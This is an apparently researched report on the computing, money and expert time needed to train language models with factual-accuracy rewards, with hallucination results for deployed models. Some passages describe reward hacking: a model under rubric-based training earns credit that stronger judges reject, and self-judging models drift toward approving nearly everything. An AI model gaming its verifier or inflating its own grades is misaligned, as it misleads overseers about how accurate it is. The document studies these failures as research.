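In each step of online training, the policy generates rollouts, a search finds evidence, a verifier turns the evidence into rewards, and an optimiser updates the policy's weights. Training on mathematics needs no search, and comparing a number with the known answer takes almost no computing, so nearly all the computing goes to generating rollouts and updating the weights. Training on long factual answers also takes a lot of computing for search and verification.

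The main FactGRPO model's answers to the test questions contained about 40 claims each. VeriScore runs one extraction call per sentence, then one search and one verdict per claim. The training run used about 4,000 prompts with four rollouts each, or 16,000 answers. If the training answers were as long as the test answers, the run needed about 640,000 searches and as many verdicts. The verifier had 70 billion parameters and the policy 8 billion, so the verifier needed roughly nine times as much arithmetic per token as the policy.

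Xilun Chen and colleagues divided the work as follows, using Nvidia H100 GPUs.

| Job | Hardware |
|---|---|
| Updating the policy | 32 GPUs |
| Extracting and verifying claims | 32 GPUs, running eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B |
| Writing rollouts | 8 GPUs |
| Searching | Calls to a paid service that queries Google |

The original run used as many GPUs for the verifier as for weight updates, and four times as many as for generating text. Amatya and colleagues list that run at 40 H100s when they compare it with their own, but this figure leaves out the verifier's GPUs.

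GPU counts show how much hardware each job had, but not which job delayed the others. Tong Chen and colleagues, who designed Binary RAR, report that computing the reward can easily become the bottleneck because retrieval and verification are both computationally heavy.

The relevance term in FactGRPO's reward adds little computation. The judge writes the reference answer and its verdict in response to a single prompt, so Xilun Chen and colleagues did not need to run another copy of the model to supply reference answers. This works only if the starting model is also the judge.

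### From two minutes to five seconds per answer

The original VeriScore program takes about two minutes to check an answer because it processes sentences and claims largely one after another. Checking 16,000 answers in a single queue would take about 533 hours, or 22 days. The 40 GPUs that write rollouts and update weights would be idle for most of that time, and the waiting would occupy them for about 21,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for an hour).

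Xilun Chen and colleagues rebuilt the program so that its steps overlap. It sends the extraction requests for all the sentences at once, then all the verdict requests, and starts new searches without waiting for earlier ones to finish. Load-balancing software spreads the requests over the eight copies of the verifier. The average check then took less than 5 seconds, which cuts the time to check the queue of 16,000 answers to about 22 hours.

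The new program reduced waiting time but may not have reduced computing. For their final evaluations, Chen and colleagues ran the original program on one H100. If the two-minute figure comes from a similar set-up, each check used about 120 GPU-seconds. The new program took five seconds on 32 GPUs, or 160 GPU-seconds. The cluster may have checked several answers at once, which would lower the GPU-seconds per check, but most of the speedup probably came from using more hardware in parallel.

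The GPU counts and checking times come from the team's own records. The team's description of the hardware doesn't include how long training took, so any total is an estimate. If answers were checked one at a time, checking determined the length of the run, and all 72 GPUs stayed reserved for 22 hours, the run used about 1,600 GPU-hours, including about 700 for the verifier. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $4,800. Overlapping checks would lower the cost, and pauses to write answers and update the model would raise it.

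Human checking would cost far more, at $64,000 for 16,000 answers, based on the $4 per answer that Min and colleagues estimated in 2023. People would also have to finish checking before each update, since the updated model generates the next rollouts.

### Offline training needs more checks but can reuse them

The offline version of FactGRPO, which used DPO, trained on 16 GPUs, less than a quarter of the online total. The GPU count understates the computing that offline training needed because it leaves out the checking of answers. To build the preference pairs, Xilun Chen and colleagues checked ten answers for each of the 4,000 prompts, or 40,000 in all, compared with 16,000 in the online run. The supervised stage that preceded both took another 30,000 checks, ten for each of its 3,000 prompts, which is almost twice as many as the online run.

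Offline training also avoids idle GPUs, because its checks finish before training starts and can run at any speed on whatever hardware is free. If the first set of pairs gives poor results, a developer can reuse the verdicts, sort the 40,000 checked answers by a different rule, such as one that gives more weight to detail, and train again without new checks. An online run with a new reward produces new answers, and each one needs a check. With FactGRPO's numbers, three online settings need 48,000 checks in total, more than the 40,000 the offline method needs for any number of settings.

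Developers of online rewards can get part of this advantage. If they store the claim counts and relevance verdict for each rollout, they can recalculate FactGRPO's reward under new weights with almost no computation. This shows which answers the new weights would have favoured, but not what the model would write after training with them.

### Stored documents instead of live searches

At an assumed price of $1 per thousand searches, FactGRPO's 640,000 searches would cost $640, much less than the GPUs, but the fee grows with the number of rollouts, claims and repeated runs. A verifier like SAFE, which runs up to five searches per claim, could need five times as many. Live searches also depend on an outside service that has to keep up with the training, and their results change over time, so the same answer may receive different rewards in two runs months apart.

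Tong Chen and colleagues avoided live searches by collecting the evidence before training. For each prompt, they ran one Google search on a reference answer, collected up to ten web pages, and dropped the prompt if fewer than three remained. During training, the program searches only the stored pages for that prompt, using BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and needs no GPU. For 4,000 prompts, this method takes about 4,000 web searches instead of 640,000, and later runs with other settings need no new searches.

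The saving reduces coverage, which Tong Chen and colleagues accept because they expect the stored pages to expose most wrong answers. Gaps in the evidence do less harm under Binary RAR than under VeriScore, which marks a claim as unsupported when it finds no evidence about it.

Wikipedia is another free substitute. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used an April 2023 copy of the English Wikipedia as evidence for the reward. They left out prompts without a corresponding Wikipedia page, which prevents missing evidence from distorting the reward but also excludes obscure subjects from training. For open-ended prompts, a single encyclopedia is a poor substitute for the web, as the reproduction's results on biographies showed.

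### One verdict for the whole answer

Binary RAR also makes fewer verifier calls, because the verifier checks the whole answer against the evidence in one call. That call includes eight passages of up to 512 tokens each, or up to about 4,100 tokens of evidence. In the VeriScore version that Tong Chen and colleagues built for comparison, each claim comes with four passages of up to 256 tokens each. An answer with 30 claims needs 30 verifier calls with up to about 30,700 tokens of evidence in total, plus the calls that extract the claims.

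VeriScore has about 7.5 times as much evidence to read as Binary RAR, but Chen and colleagues report that Binary RAR processed answers only two to four times as fast, depending on their length, with four copies of Qwen3-32B on eight H100s. One likely reason the speedup was smaller is that a verifier also spends time writing its verdict. The speedup should be largest for long answers, because VeriScore makes more calls when an answer contains more claims.

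A single verdict takes less compute but is noisier. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a related task, following instructions with several requirements. If a verifier judges K requirements separately and its errors are independent, the average of the K verdicts has a variance of at most 1/(4K). For 20 requirements, the standard deviation is at most about 0.11, compared with up to 0.5 for a single yes-or-no verdict. Averaging helps less when errors are correlated, as they would be if one misleading web page affected several claims.

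Dash and colleagues also show that averaging biases the reward. It gives points to answers that fail some of the requirements, so its target is slightly different from full success. The averaged reward is sure to give better updates only if the reduction in noise outweighs this bias. Their proof concerns checklists, but the same tradeoff applies to claims. A developer who chooses one verdict per answer needs fewer verifier calls, but some of that saving may go to extra rollouts to average out the noise.

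### Short answers and repeated sampling

Grading a short answer requires no claim extraction or search, only one call that compares the answer with a reference. But finding out what the model knows can take a lot of computing. For some experiments, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question to find the questions the model could not answer. At that rate, the model must generate 256,000 answers for every 1,000 questions, and all of them must be graded before training starts.

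TruthRL's standard version skips this step and did just as well without it. Replacing the language model that grades the answers with a rule-based program would save more computation, but the model trained that way abstained on nearly every question.

Sampling can also replace some of the training. Wei and colleagues asked the untrained Llama model each question several times and took the majority answer. As the number of samples rose, wrong answers became less common, while both correct answers and abstentions became more common. This method needs no further training, but with eight samples per question, a service would use about eight times the computing for each answer for as long as it runs, whereas a training run happens once. For a model with few users, or one that a team plans to replace soon, sampling could still use less computing overall.

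### Models that check their own answers

A model can also serve as its own verifier, so the GPUs don't need to hold a second model. Wen and colleagues do this in Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH). The model in training writes an answer, splits it into sentences and lists the factual statements in each. It then compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative each statement is, from 1 to 5. The program attaches the resulting reward to the last token of the statement, so a false date lowers the reward for the statement that contains it.

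The method needs no separate model, but it does not reduce the number of calls. An answer with 30 statements still needs 30 verdicts and 30 ratings, plus the extraction. These calls go to a smaller model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so each token takes roughly a ninth of the arithmetic that a 70-billion-parameter verifier would need.

Wen and colleagues tested whether self-checking made the reward worse. They trained two models, each with several judges, and measured the average share of correct statements over two question sets and a set of biographies. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, did the final scoring.

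| Judge during training | Training Qwen2.5 7B | Training Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, fixed | 0.643 | 0.663 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | 0.666 | 0.675 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fixed | 0.668 | 0.679 |
| The model in training | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Self-checking did at least as well as any of the fixed judges, so the saving did not visibly reduce accuracy. The Llama model also kept more detail with self-checking, writing 17.3 correct statements per biography when it judged itself and 6.8 when Qwen2.5 7B judged it. But none of the fixed judges was much larger than the models in training, so the experiment shows that a small model can replace another small judge, not how it compares with a verifier of the size that FactGRPO used. The Qwen model also answered only 59% of the biography prompts after training, down from 73%.

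Self-checking can fail badly in other settings. With a separate verifier, the policy can raise its reward only by writing answers that the verifier accepts. When one set of weights does both jobs, training can also raise the reward by making the verifier more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the end state, in which the verifier approves almost everything, "always-yes collapse". In their test, a model that judged its own instruction-following without safeguards fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check by rule. Over the same steps, the model judged its own answers more and more favorably.

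The remedy was to train the verifier on both labelled examples and stored examples from earlier in training, and to penalise it for approving items indiscriminately. This stabilised the training, but it brings back some of the work that self-checking was meant to avoid, because for facts the labelled examples would need reliable verdicts from people or a stronger verifier.

RLFH did not collapse in this way. One possible reason is that its verifier judges each statement against a retrieved passage, which leaves less room for leniency. Another is that the version of Soft-SVeRL that collapsed, unlike RLFH, trained on the verifier's output as well as on the answers. Neither paper tests these explanations. Wen and colleagues warn that a model could make an error and then approve it, and that people might find such errors hard to detect. Any team that uses self-checking should therefore regularly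 score a sample of answers with an independent verifier, which takes far less compute than using that verifier on every rollout.

### Each reward setting needs its own run

Designing a reward takes more computing than one training run, because nobody knows the right weights in advance. Xilun Chen and colleagues report five versions of FactGRPO's reward with different weights for detail and relevance, and each version needed its own run. Together, the five runs made about 80,000 checks, which would take 111 hours in a single queue at 5 seconds each. By the estimate above, they used up to 8,000 GPU-hours.

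Five settings is a small search. Testing three values for each of the two weights would require nine combinations. Running each combination three times would show how much results vary by chance, but would bring the total to 27 runs and 432,000 checks. The queue would take 600 hours even with the fast program, and human checkers would cost $1.7 million at $4 per answer.

Every trained model also needs testing, and Xilun Chen and colleagues used the slow original VeriScore for that. Five of their six test sets contain 1,347 questions in total, which take about 45 hours per model at two minutes each. They split the work over several GPUs, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the GPU-hours. Testing 27 models this way would take about 1,200 hours.

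Training has other settings to choose besides the reward's weights. Binary RAR has no reward weights, but Tong Chen and colleagues still had to set the KL penalty separately for each model and run ten tests of general ability to decide when to stop training. In the reproduction, Amatya and colleagues needed five runs of KnowRL to find out how strongly its refusals depend on the learning rate and the supervised stage.

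Published accounts usually describe the hardware for the runs that appear in the results. Xilun Chen and colleagues also mention early experiments, including the one that produced the answer about Leon Wildes, but don't report how much computing those experiments used. Developing FactGRPO therefore took more computing than any total based on the published runs.

### What the reproduction measured

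The best-documented costs come from Amatya and colleagues, who report GPU-hours for the whole project.

| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training all five methods on one starting model | about 140 |
| Rebuilding FLAME with a 70-billion-parameter model | 547 |
| Rebuilding the other four methods in their original set-ups | 80 |
| Evaluation | at least 70 |

The total is at least 837 GPU-hours, or about $2,500 at the assumed $3 per hour. FLAME accounts for 547 of those hours, almost two thirds, because its model is so large. It trained all 70 billion weights on two H200 GPUs, a newer chip with more memory, and still had to keep the optimiser's working data in ordinary computer memory. A step of supervised training took about 260 seconds and a step of DPO about 500. If both GPUs ran throughout, the training took more than 11 days.

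Evaluation took at least half as many GPU-hours as training the five methods for the common comparison. It also involved paid calls to outside models such as GPT-4o, which GPU-hours don't include. Amatya and colleagues had not recorded what they were billed, so they estimated those costs from the number of calls and the list prices.

Their figures also give an upper limit on the cost of the experiment that would do most to settle the dispute over FactGRPO. Neither of their two 400-step runs can have taken more than 140 GPU-hours. At the same speed, the full run, which they put at about 3,700 steps, would take less than 1,300 GPU-hours, and three repetitions less than 3,900, or about $12,000. These figures assume training only an adapter, as they did. Training all the weights, as in the original, would cost more, and paid verifier calls would add to the cost. The sum is large for a small university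 group but modest for a company.

### Larger runs

The runs described so far are small by the standards of reinforcement learning on mathematics. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how results improve with more computing. Their largest single run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about 60 times the estimate for FactGRPO's main run.

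They found that progress follows an S-shaped curve, which they write as

gain at compute C = (maximum gain) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the amount of computing at which a run reaches half the maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, a run gets about 9% of the maximum gain at a tenth of C_mid and 90% at nine times C_mid. Khatri and colleagues fit the curve to the early part of a run and use it to predict the rest. They also found that some choices in the training recipe raise the maximum, while others only help a run reach it sooner.

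In a short test of a factual reward, a small gain after 400 steps is consistent with a reward that will never achieve much, but also with a good reward that is still early in its learning curve. Results at several points in training could help tell them apart, but a single result at the end of a short run can't. Developers who compare reward weights in short runs to save money face the same problem, because the weights that lead early may not reach the highest maximum.

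The curve may not hold for factual rewards. Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics, where checking takes almost no compute and a rising reward means more correct answers. With factual rewards, each extra GPU-hour of training requires more checks, so total compute rises faster than it does in mathematics. With an imperfect verifier, the reward can also keep rising after the answers have stopped getting more accurate. A forecast for a factual reward would therefore need measurements at each point on the curve from a second verifier, independent of the one used in training.

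## Human time and expertise needed to design and tune a reward

More computing power lets a team try more reward settings, but people still have to choose the settings and judge the results. Papers on factual rewards often list the GPUs used but seldom the hours people spent on these choices. Most evidence on human effort comes from studies of practitioners working on small tasks and from what other teams needed to repeat a published method.

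### Who can make each decision

| Decision | What depends on it | Who has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a claim | The precision of the Curie biography ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 under different rules | A subject expert who has also read the extractor's output |
| Which sources to trust | Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web cut precision by about 20 points | A subject expert |
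| How bad an error is compared with a refusal | Raising TruthRL's reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 removed 4 wrong answers per hundred questions and 6 correct ones | The people who rely on the answers |
| Weights for precision, detail and relevance | A larger detail weight gave FactGRPO's answers 15 more supported claims, but a judge liked them less | Users for the balance, an engineer for the numbers |
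| KL penalty | At a third of the value that worked, Binary RAR produced short, uninformative answers | An engineer, after test runs on that model |
| When to stop training | The reward can keep rising after the answers stop improving | An engineer for the scores, a subject expert for the answers |

Several of these decisions need two kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. Suppose a physician thinks a model should state a drug dose only if it is at least 95% sure. If a correct answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0, the penalty for an error has to be 19 points. The physician is unlikely to know that, and an engineer has no basis for choosing 95%. The engineer also has to know that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can lower the threshold to about 50% when most rollouts abstain, whatever the penalty.

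In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) write that in real applications, a domain expert usually expresses preferences and constraints, and a reinforcement learning practitioner tries to write a reward that satisfies them.

### Watching practitioners design rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people, mostly graduate students with experience or training in reinforcement learning, design a reward. Each participant had an hour to choose the reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten earned a bonus.

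The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from a simple reward of 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, but 97% of participants added other incentives.

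Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one layout of the grid. One participant's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 0.3 for being only hungry. Because an agent maximises the total over time, the best policy under this reward was to stand at the water and drink forever, although the numbers look like a sensible ranking of the four situations. The point KnowRL gives for refusing to answer works in a similar way when a model knows few of the answers.

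Booth and colleagues also found that practitioners tend to fit a reward to one training set-up. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The test replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the final choice may still have been better in the original set-up.

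A separate experiment without participants shows how this can happen. It trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same game and ranked the rewards by the agents' performance. When the learning rate or the discount factor (how much later rewards count) changed, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one, at 0.04 to 0.12. This suggests that a reward that worked for one team may need tuning again when another team changes the learning rate.

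The 2025 study by Muslimani and colleagues used the same game but set an easier task. Eleven practitioners saw pairs of finished rewards and picked the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded games. With only the rewards and the recordings, they picked the better reward 65% of the time, and 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance.

In a second condition, they also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert, and their success rate rose to 93%. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is the number of pairs that the reward and the expert rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs.

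A developer could apply the score to factual rewards without training anything. For example, an expert might be given three answers to the prompt about the humorist Shaolin: a relevant biography with 15 of 20 claims supported, "I don't know", and an accurate account of the Shaolin Temple. The expert would probably rank them in that order. FactGRPO's precision term, S/(T + 1), gives 0.71 to the biography and 0 to "I don't know", and it gave 0.84 to the account of the temple in the reproduction. The reward's ranking matches the expert's on one pair and differs on two, so the score is −0.33. This check would have caught the problem before training, but it cannot catch a behaviour that none of the ranked answers shows.

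Choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Five of them worked without seeing the coefficient. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts. The six who saw the coefficient made 44 adjustments on average and reported about 30% less mental workload, and their agents landed on the pad in 63% of attempts.

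The standard error for the group without the score was also 20 points. With five people, that is possible only if one reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The gap between 20% and 63% could therefore change a lot in a new sample.

These studies are stronger evidence that reward design is error-prone than they are of any particular failure rate. With 30 participants, a failure rate of 53% is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 70%. The participants worked alone for about an hour, while a team training a language model can take months. Their most common mistake, ignoring how rewards add up over many steps, has no exact counterpart when a program scores each answer once. Researchers can measure success exactly in a grid game, but people who design factual rewards have only an imperfect verifier, so they may not notice a bad design.

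### What it takes to repeat a published method

The reproduction by Amatya and colleagues provides case reports on what a second team has to work out for itself.

| Method | Gap | What the gap required |
|---|---|---|
| KnowRL | The released code sets a learning rate ten times higher than the paper's and leaves the starting model blank | Five training runs to separate the causes of the refusals |
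| FactGRPO | The released settings give detail a weight of zero; the prompts for online training had to come from another file | A comparison with each version in the paper; recovery of 3,706 of about 4,000 prompts |
| FLAME | The team released neither its code nor its reward models | New training data, including 20,000 generated instructions, and substitute reward models |
| FactAlign | The current test set is a regenerated version | Scoring the original and the trained model side by side |
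| FAITH | The released settings train the reward model for half as long as the paper says | A choice between the two versions |

KnowRL's mismatch requires the most experiments because the formula that Ren and colleagues published doesn't specify which learning rate to use. To choose one, someone has to check refusal rates during training, since the average reward alone doesn't show whether a model is learning caution or refusing too often.

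FactGRPO's zero weight matches the paper's main model, but a reader who sees three terms in the formula could easily mistake it for an oversight, restore a nonzero weight, and train a different model from the one in the headline results. A careful reading of the paper is enough to avoid this mistake, provided the reader suspects that something needs checking.

Careful work cannot make up for FLAME's missing reward models. The reproduction had to use substitutes, so even though it was the most expensive of the five rebuilds, it did not settle how the method affects helpfulness.

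The remaining gaps are smaller but still take time to find. Regenerating the FactAlign test set shifted scores by about 19 points for identical model weights, so comparing a new score with the published one would show a large change unrelated to training.

Coding agents can now do some of this work. Amatya and colleagues used Claude Code to help run their experiments and write analysis scripts, but choosing substitutes for the missing parts still required people who understood what each part did.

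Five methods are too few to estimate how common such gaps are, and all five come from research papers, so they provide little evidence about commercial developers' internal records. They also reflect the effort of repeating a method, which may be much less than that of inventing it.

### Criteria written by experts

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight earned. If an answer meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points and misses one worth 2, it scores 0.8. Rubrics let subject experts specify what a good answer contains without knowing reinforcement learning, and they can account for omissions, which claim-checking does not detect.

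Writing rubric criteria takes many experts. For HealthBench (2025), a test of 5,000 health conversations, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote more than 48,000 criteria, or about 185 each. If writing and reviewing each criterion took five minutes, the whole set took about 4,000 hours. Training sets can be larger. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained on 12,519 medical prompts. At ten criteria per prompt and the same pace, physicians would need more than 10,000 hours to write the criteria.

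Expert time spent on grading criteria can cost far more than applying them. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with complicated instructions and an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, about 3,000 in all. At five minutes per criterion, curating them would take about 250 hours. The language model that graded answers against these criteria cost about $12 for the whole training run.

That run still needed someone to decide when to stop. The average training score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data and then fell. The paper reports an improvement from 0.756 to 0.795 on 81 prompts, but the best of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) was chosen on those same prompts. Choosing and testing on the same prompts tends to overstate a gain, so a careful developer would need a third set of prompts, and experts would have to write more criteria for it.

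Experts also disagree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues note that leading language models agree with human graders on HealthBench about as much as the graders agree with one another. A team that wants better labels has to pay several experts to discuss the same answers.

### Criteria written by models

Because expert criteria are scarce, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used language models to write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt for medicine and science, based on reference answers. The models also marked each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. With this method, people don't have to write the criteria, but every prompt needs a trusted reference answer. If a program adds up the points, someone also has to decide how many points an "essential" criterion is worth.

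*Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) needs fewer references. It has a model derive criteria from examples of incorrect reasoning, using a small set of known solutions. It tested this on mathematics, where reasoning errors are much easier to check for than in a biography.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a language model to generate the dimensions of its medical rubrics from a single written prompt. A mistake in that prompt could affect every rubric made with it, so the person who writes it needs medical knowledge. The paper warns that its trained models are not validated for clinical use.

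Another way to automate the design is to learn the weights from an expert's choices. Muslimani and colleagues turned their agreement score into a training objective, so a program adjusts the reward until the reward ranks pairs of behaviours as the expert does. In three simulated control tasks, this method did at least as well as the standard one. They also prove that, in the idealised limit, the expert's mistakes don't change which reward is best if each choice is more likely right than wrong. The practitioner no longer has to adjust weights 50 times, but an expert has to compare pairs of behaviours. For the lunar lander study, one of the researchers reviewed 148 pairs of video clips.

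Comparing two factual answers would take longer than watching two clips, because the expert has to check the facts. At the estimate of $4 per long answer, 148 pairs would cost about $1,200. That is cheap compared with a training run, but there is no evidence yet that 148 comparisons would be enough for a reward that covers many subjects.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with existing rubrics and two verifiers, and had three stronger models from different companies check the verifiers' verdicts. The cheaper verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with these judges on 83% of medical criteria, and the more expensive one, gpt-oss-120b, on 92%.

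At regular intervals, the researchers measured how often all three judges rejected credit that the model had newly started to earn on a criterion. On medical prompts, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the cheaper verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the better one. HealthBench scores showed the same difference. Under the cheaper verifier, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. A nine-point difference in agreement is enough to matter, so someone has to test candidate verifiers against better judges before training.

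A good verifier did not make up for gaps in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without them preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. A rubric can give negative weights to things an answer should avoid, but every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight. An answer could therefore meet every criterion, add a false statement that none of them covered, and keep its full score.

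Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to automate the decision about when to stop training. They sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the model is to give those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores peaked, and computing it needs no outside judge. But the gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric. Finding errors the rubric doesn't cover still takes a person who knows the subject and reads the answers.

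## Evidence from deployed models

Most of the controlled experiments trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The systems in everyday use are much larger. Published test results can show whether these systems became more accurate, but they are much weaker evidence of why.

### Reasoning models and their predecessors

Xilun Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of long-form questions. On average, DeepSeek-R1 was 10 points less precise than DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B was 13 points less precise than Qwen 2.5 32B. In both pairs, the reasoning model was less precise on all six sets.

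The reasoning model QwQ gave more supported claims per answer than Qwen (27.3 against 21.9), but also roughly twice as many unsupported ones. R1, the other reasoning model, gave fewer supported claims than V3 (27.0 against 30.7) and more unsupported ones. GPT-4o still preferred R1's answers to V3's in 55% of comparisons.

### OpenAI's short-question results, from o1 to GPT-5

Developers often publish a system card, a document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI (2025) released the card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025 and the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) in August. Both give the share of SimpleQA questions that each model answered correctly and the share on which it hallucinated. Each model abstained on the rest. GPT-5 came as a fast model (main) and a reasoning model (thinking), each with smaller versions.

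| Card | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| | o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| | GPT-5 main | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| | GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| | GPT-5 thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The change from o1 to o3 was clearer on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o1 got 47% right and 16% wrong, while o3 got 59% right and 33% wrong. Per 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more, giving 12 more correct answers and 17 more errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. Subtracting a point for each error puts o1 ahead, 31 to 26. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and said that finding the cause would take more research.

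GPT-5 thinking-mini got slightly fewer questions right than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors, because it declined half the questions. Kalai and colleagues use this comparison to show that ranking by accuracy alone favours the model that guesses. The full-sized GPT-5 thinking changed much less: it still attempted 95% of the questions and was wrong on 40%.

The error rate listed for o3 fell from 51% in the April card to 46% in the August card, a difference almost as large as the six points between o3 and GPT-5 thinking. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of older models, so their values may differ from those at launch. The August card specifies that the models had no web access on SimpleQA, while the April card doesn't mention web access for this test. Comparing models within one card is therefore safer than comparing them across two.

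### Long answers with and without search

For long answers, OpenAI used prompts from LongFact and FActScore. Its o3 model listed the claims relevant to the prompt, checked them in groups of ten with a web browser, and marked each one true, false or unsure. Counting only relevant claims prevents a model from lowering its error rate by adding true but irrelevant ones.

The table shows the percentage of claims with errors, taken from two charts that OpenAI published with the GPT-5 card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The LongFact questions in the table are about specific things, such as people or places.

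| Model | LongFact, no search | LongFact, search | Biographies, no search | Biographies, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | not given | 5.6 | not given |
| o3 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 24.2 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Without search, o3 made more than four times as many errors in biographies as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. The difference is in the same direction as in the DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons. GPT-5 thinking also reasons, yet it made fewer errors than GPT-4o in biographies and only slightly more on LongFact. Training a model to reason therefore doesn't have to make it less accurate.

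Search reduced o3's errors in biographies by about three quarters. Comparing an older model without search to a newer one with it could therefore show a large improvement even if the two were equally accurate without search. A model with search also still needs to recognize when it can't answer reliably. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* quotes a *Nature* report in which a researcher tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o on academic citations. Without internet access, GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of them wrong.

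These error rates are far lower than those in the academic papers. VeriScore found no support for about 60% of the claims in DeepSeek-V3's biographies. Much of the gap probably comes from the method, since VeriScore checks claims against short search excerpts and counts inconclusive results as unsupported, while OpenAI's grader could open web pages. The two tests also used different biography prompts.

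OpenAI also tested the models with search enabled, using prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations, and *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
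| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5 thinking gave about 0.5 fewer correct claims per response than o3, so shorter answers cannot explain most of the improvement. The grader is a weaker part of the evidence, because people who checked its claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tends to find more real errors than the people did. The comparison still depends on the grader making similar mistakes about both models.

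GPT-5 did almost no better than GPT-4o on a test of how accurately models summarise documents. Vectara, a company that builds search-based AI tools, measures how often a model's summary departs from the source document. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o.

### Each new model, a new test

OpenAI's later figures are hard to combine into one series. AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows*, a secondary report on the GPT-5.2 card, gives error rates per claim of 1.1% for GPT-5 thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. The shares of responses with a major error are 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%. Both rates rose with GPT-5.1 and then fell with GPT-5.2. But in August 2025, GPT-5 thinking had rates of 4.5% and 4.8% on these two measures. If the report is right, the rate per claim fell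 to a quarter and the rate per response rose by half for a model with the same name, so the test must have changed a great deal.

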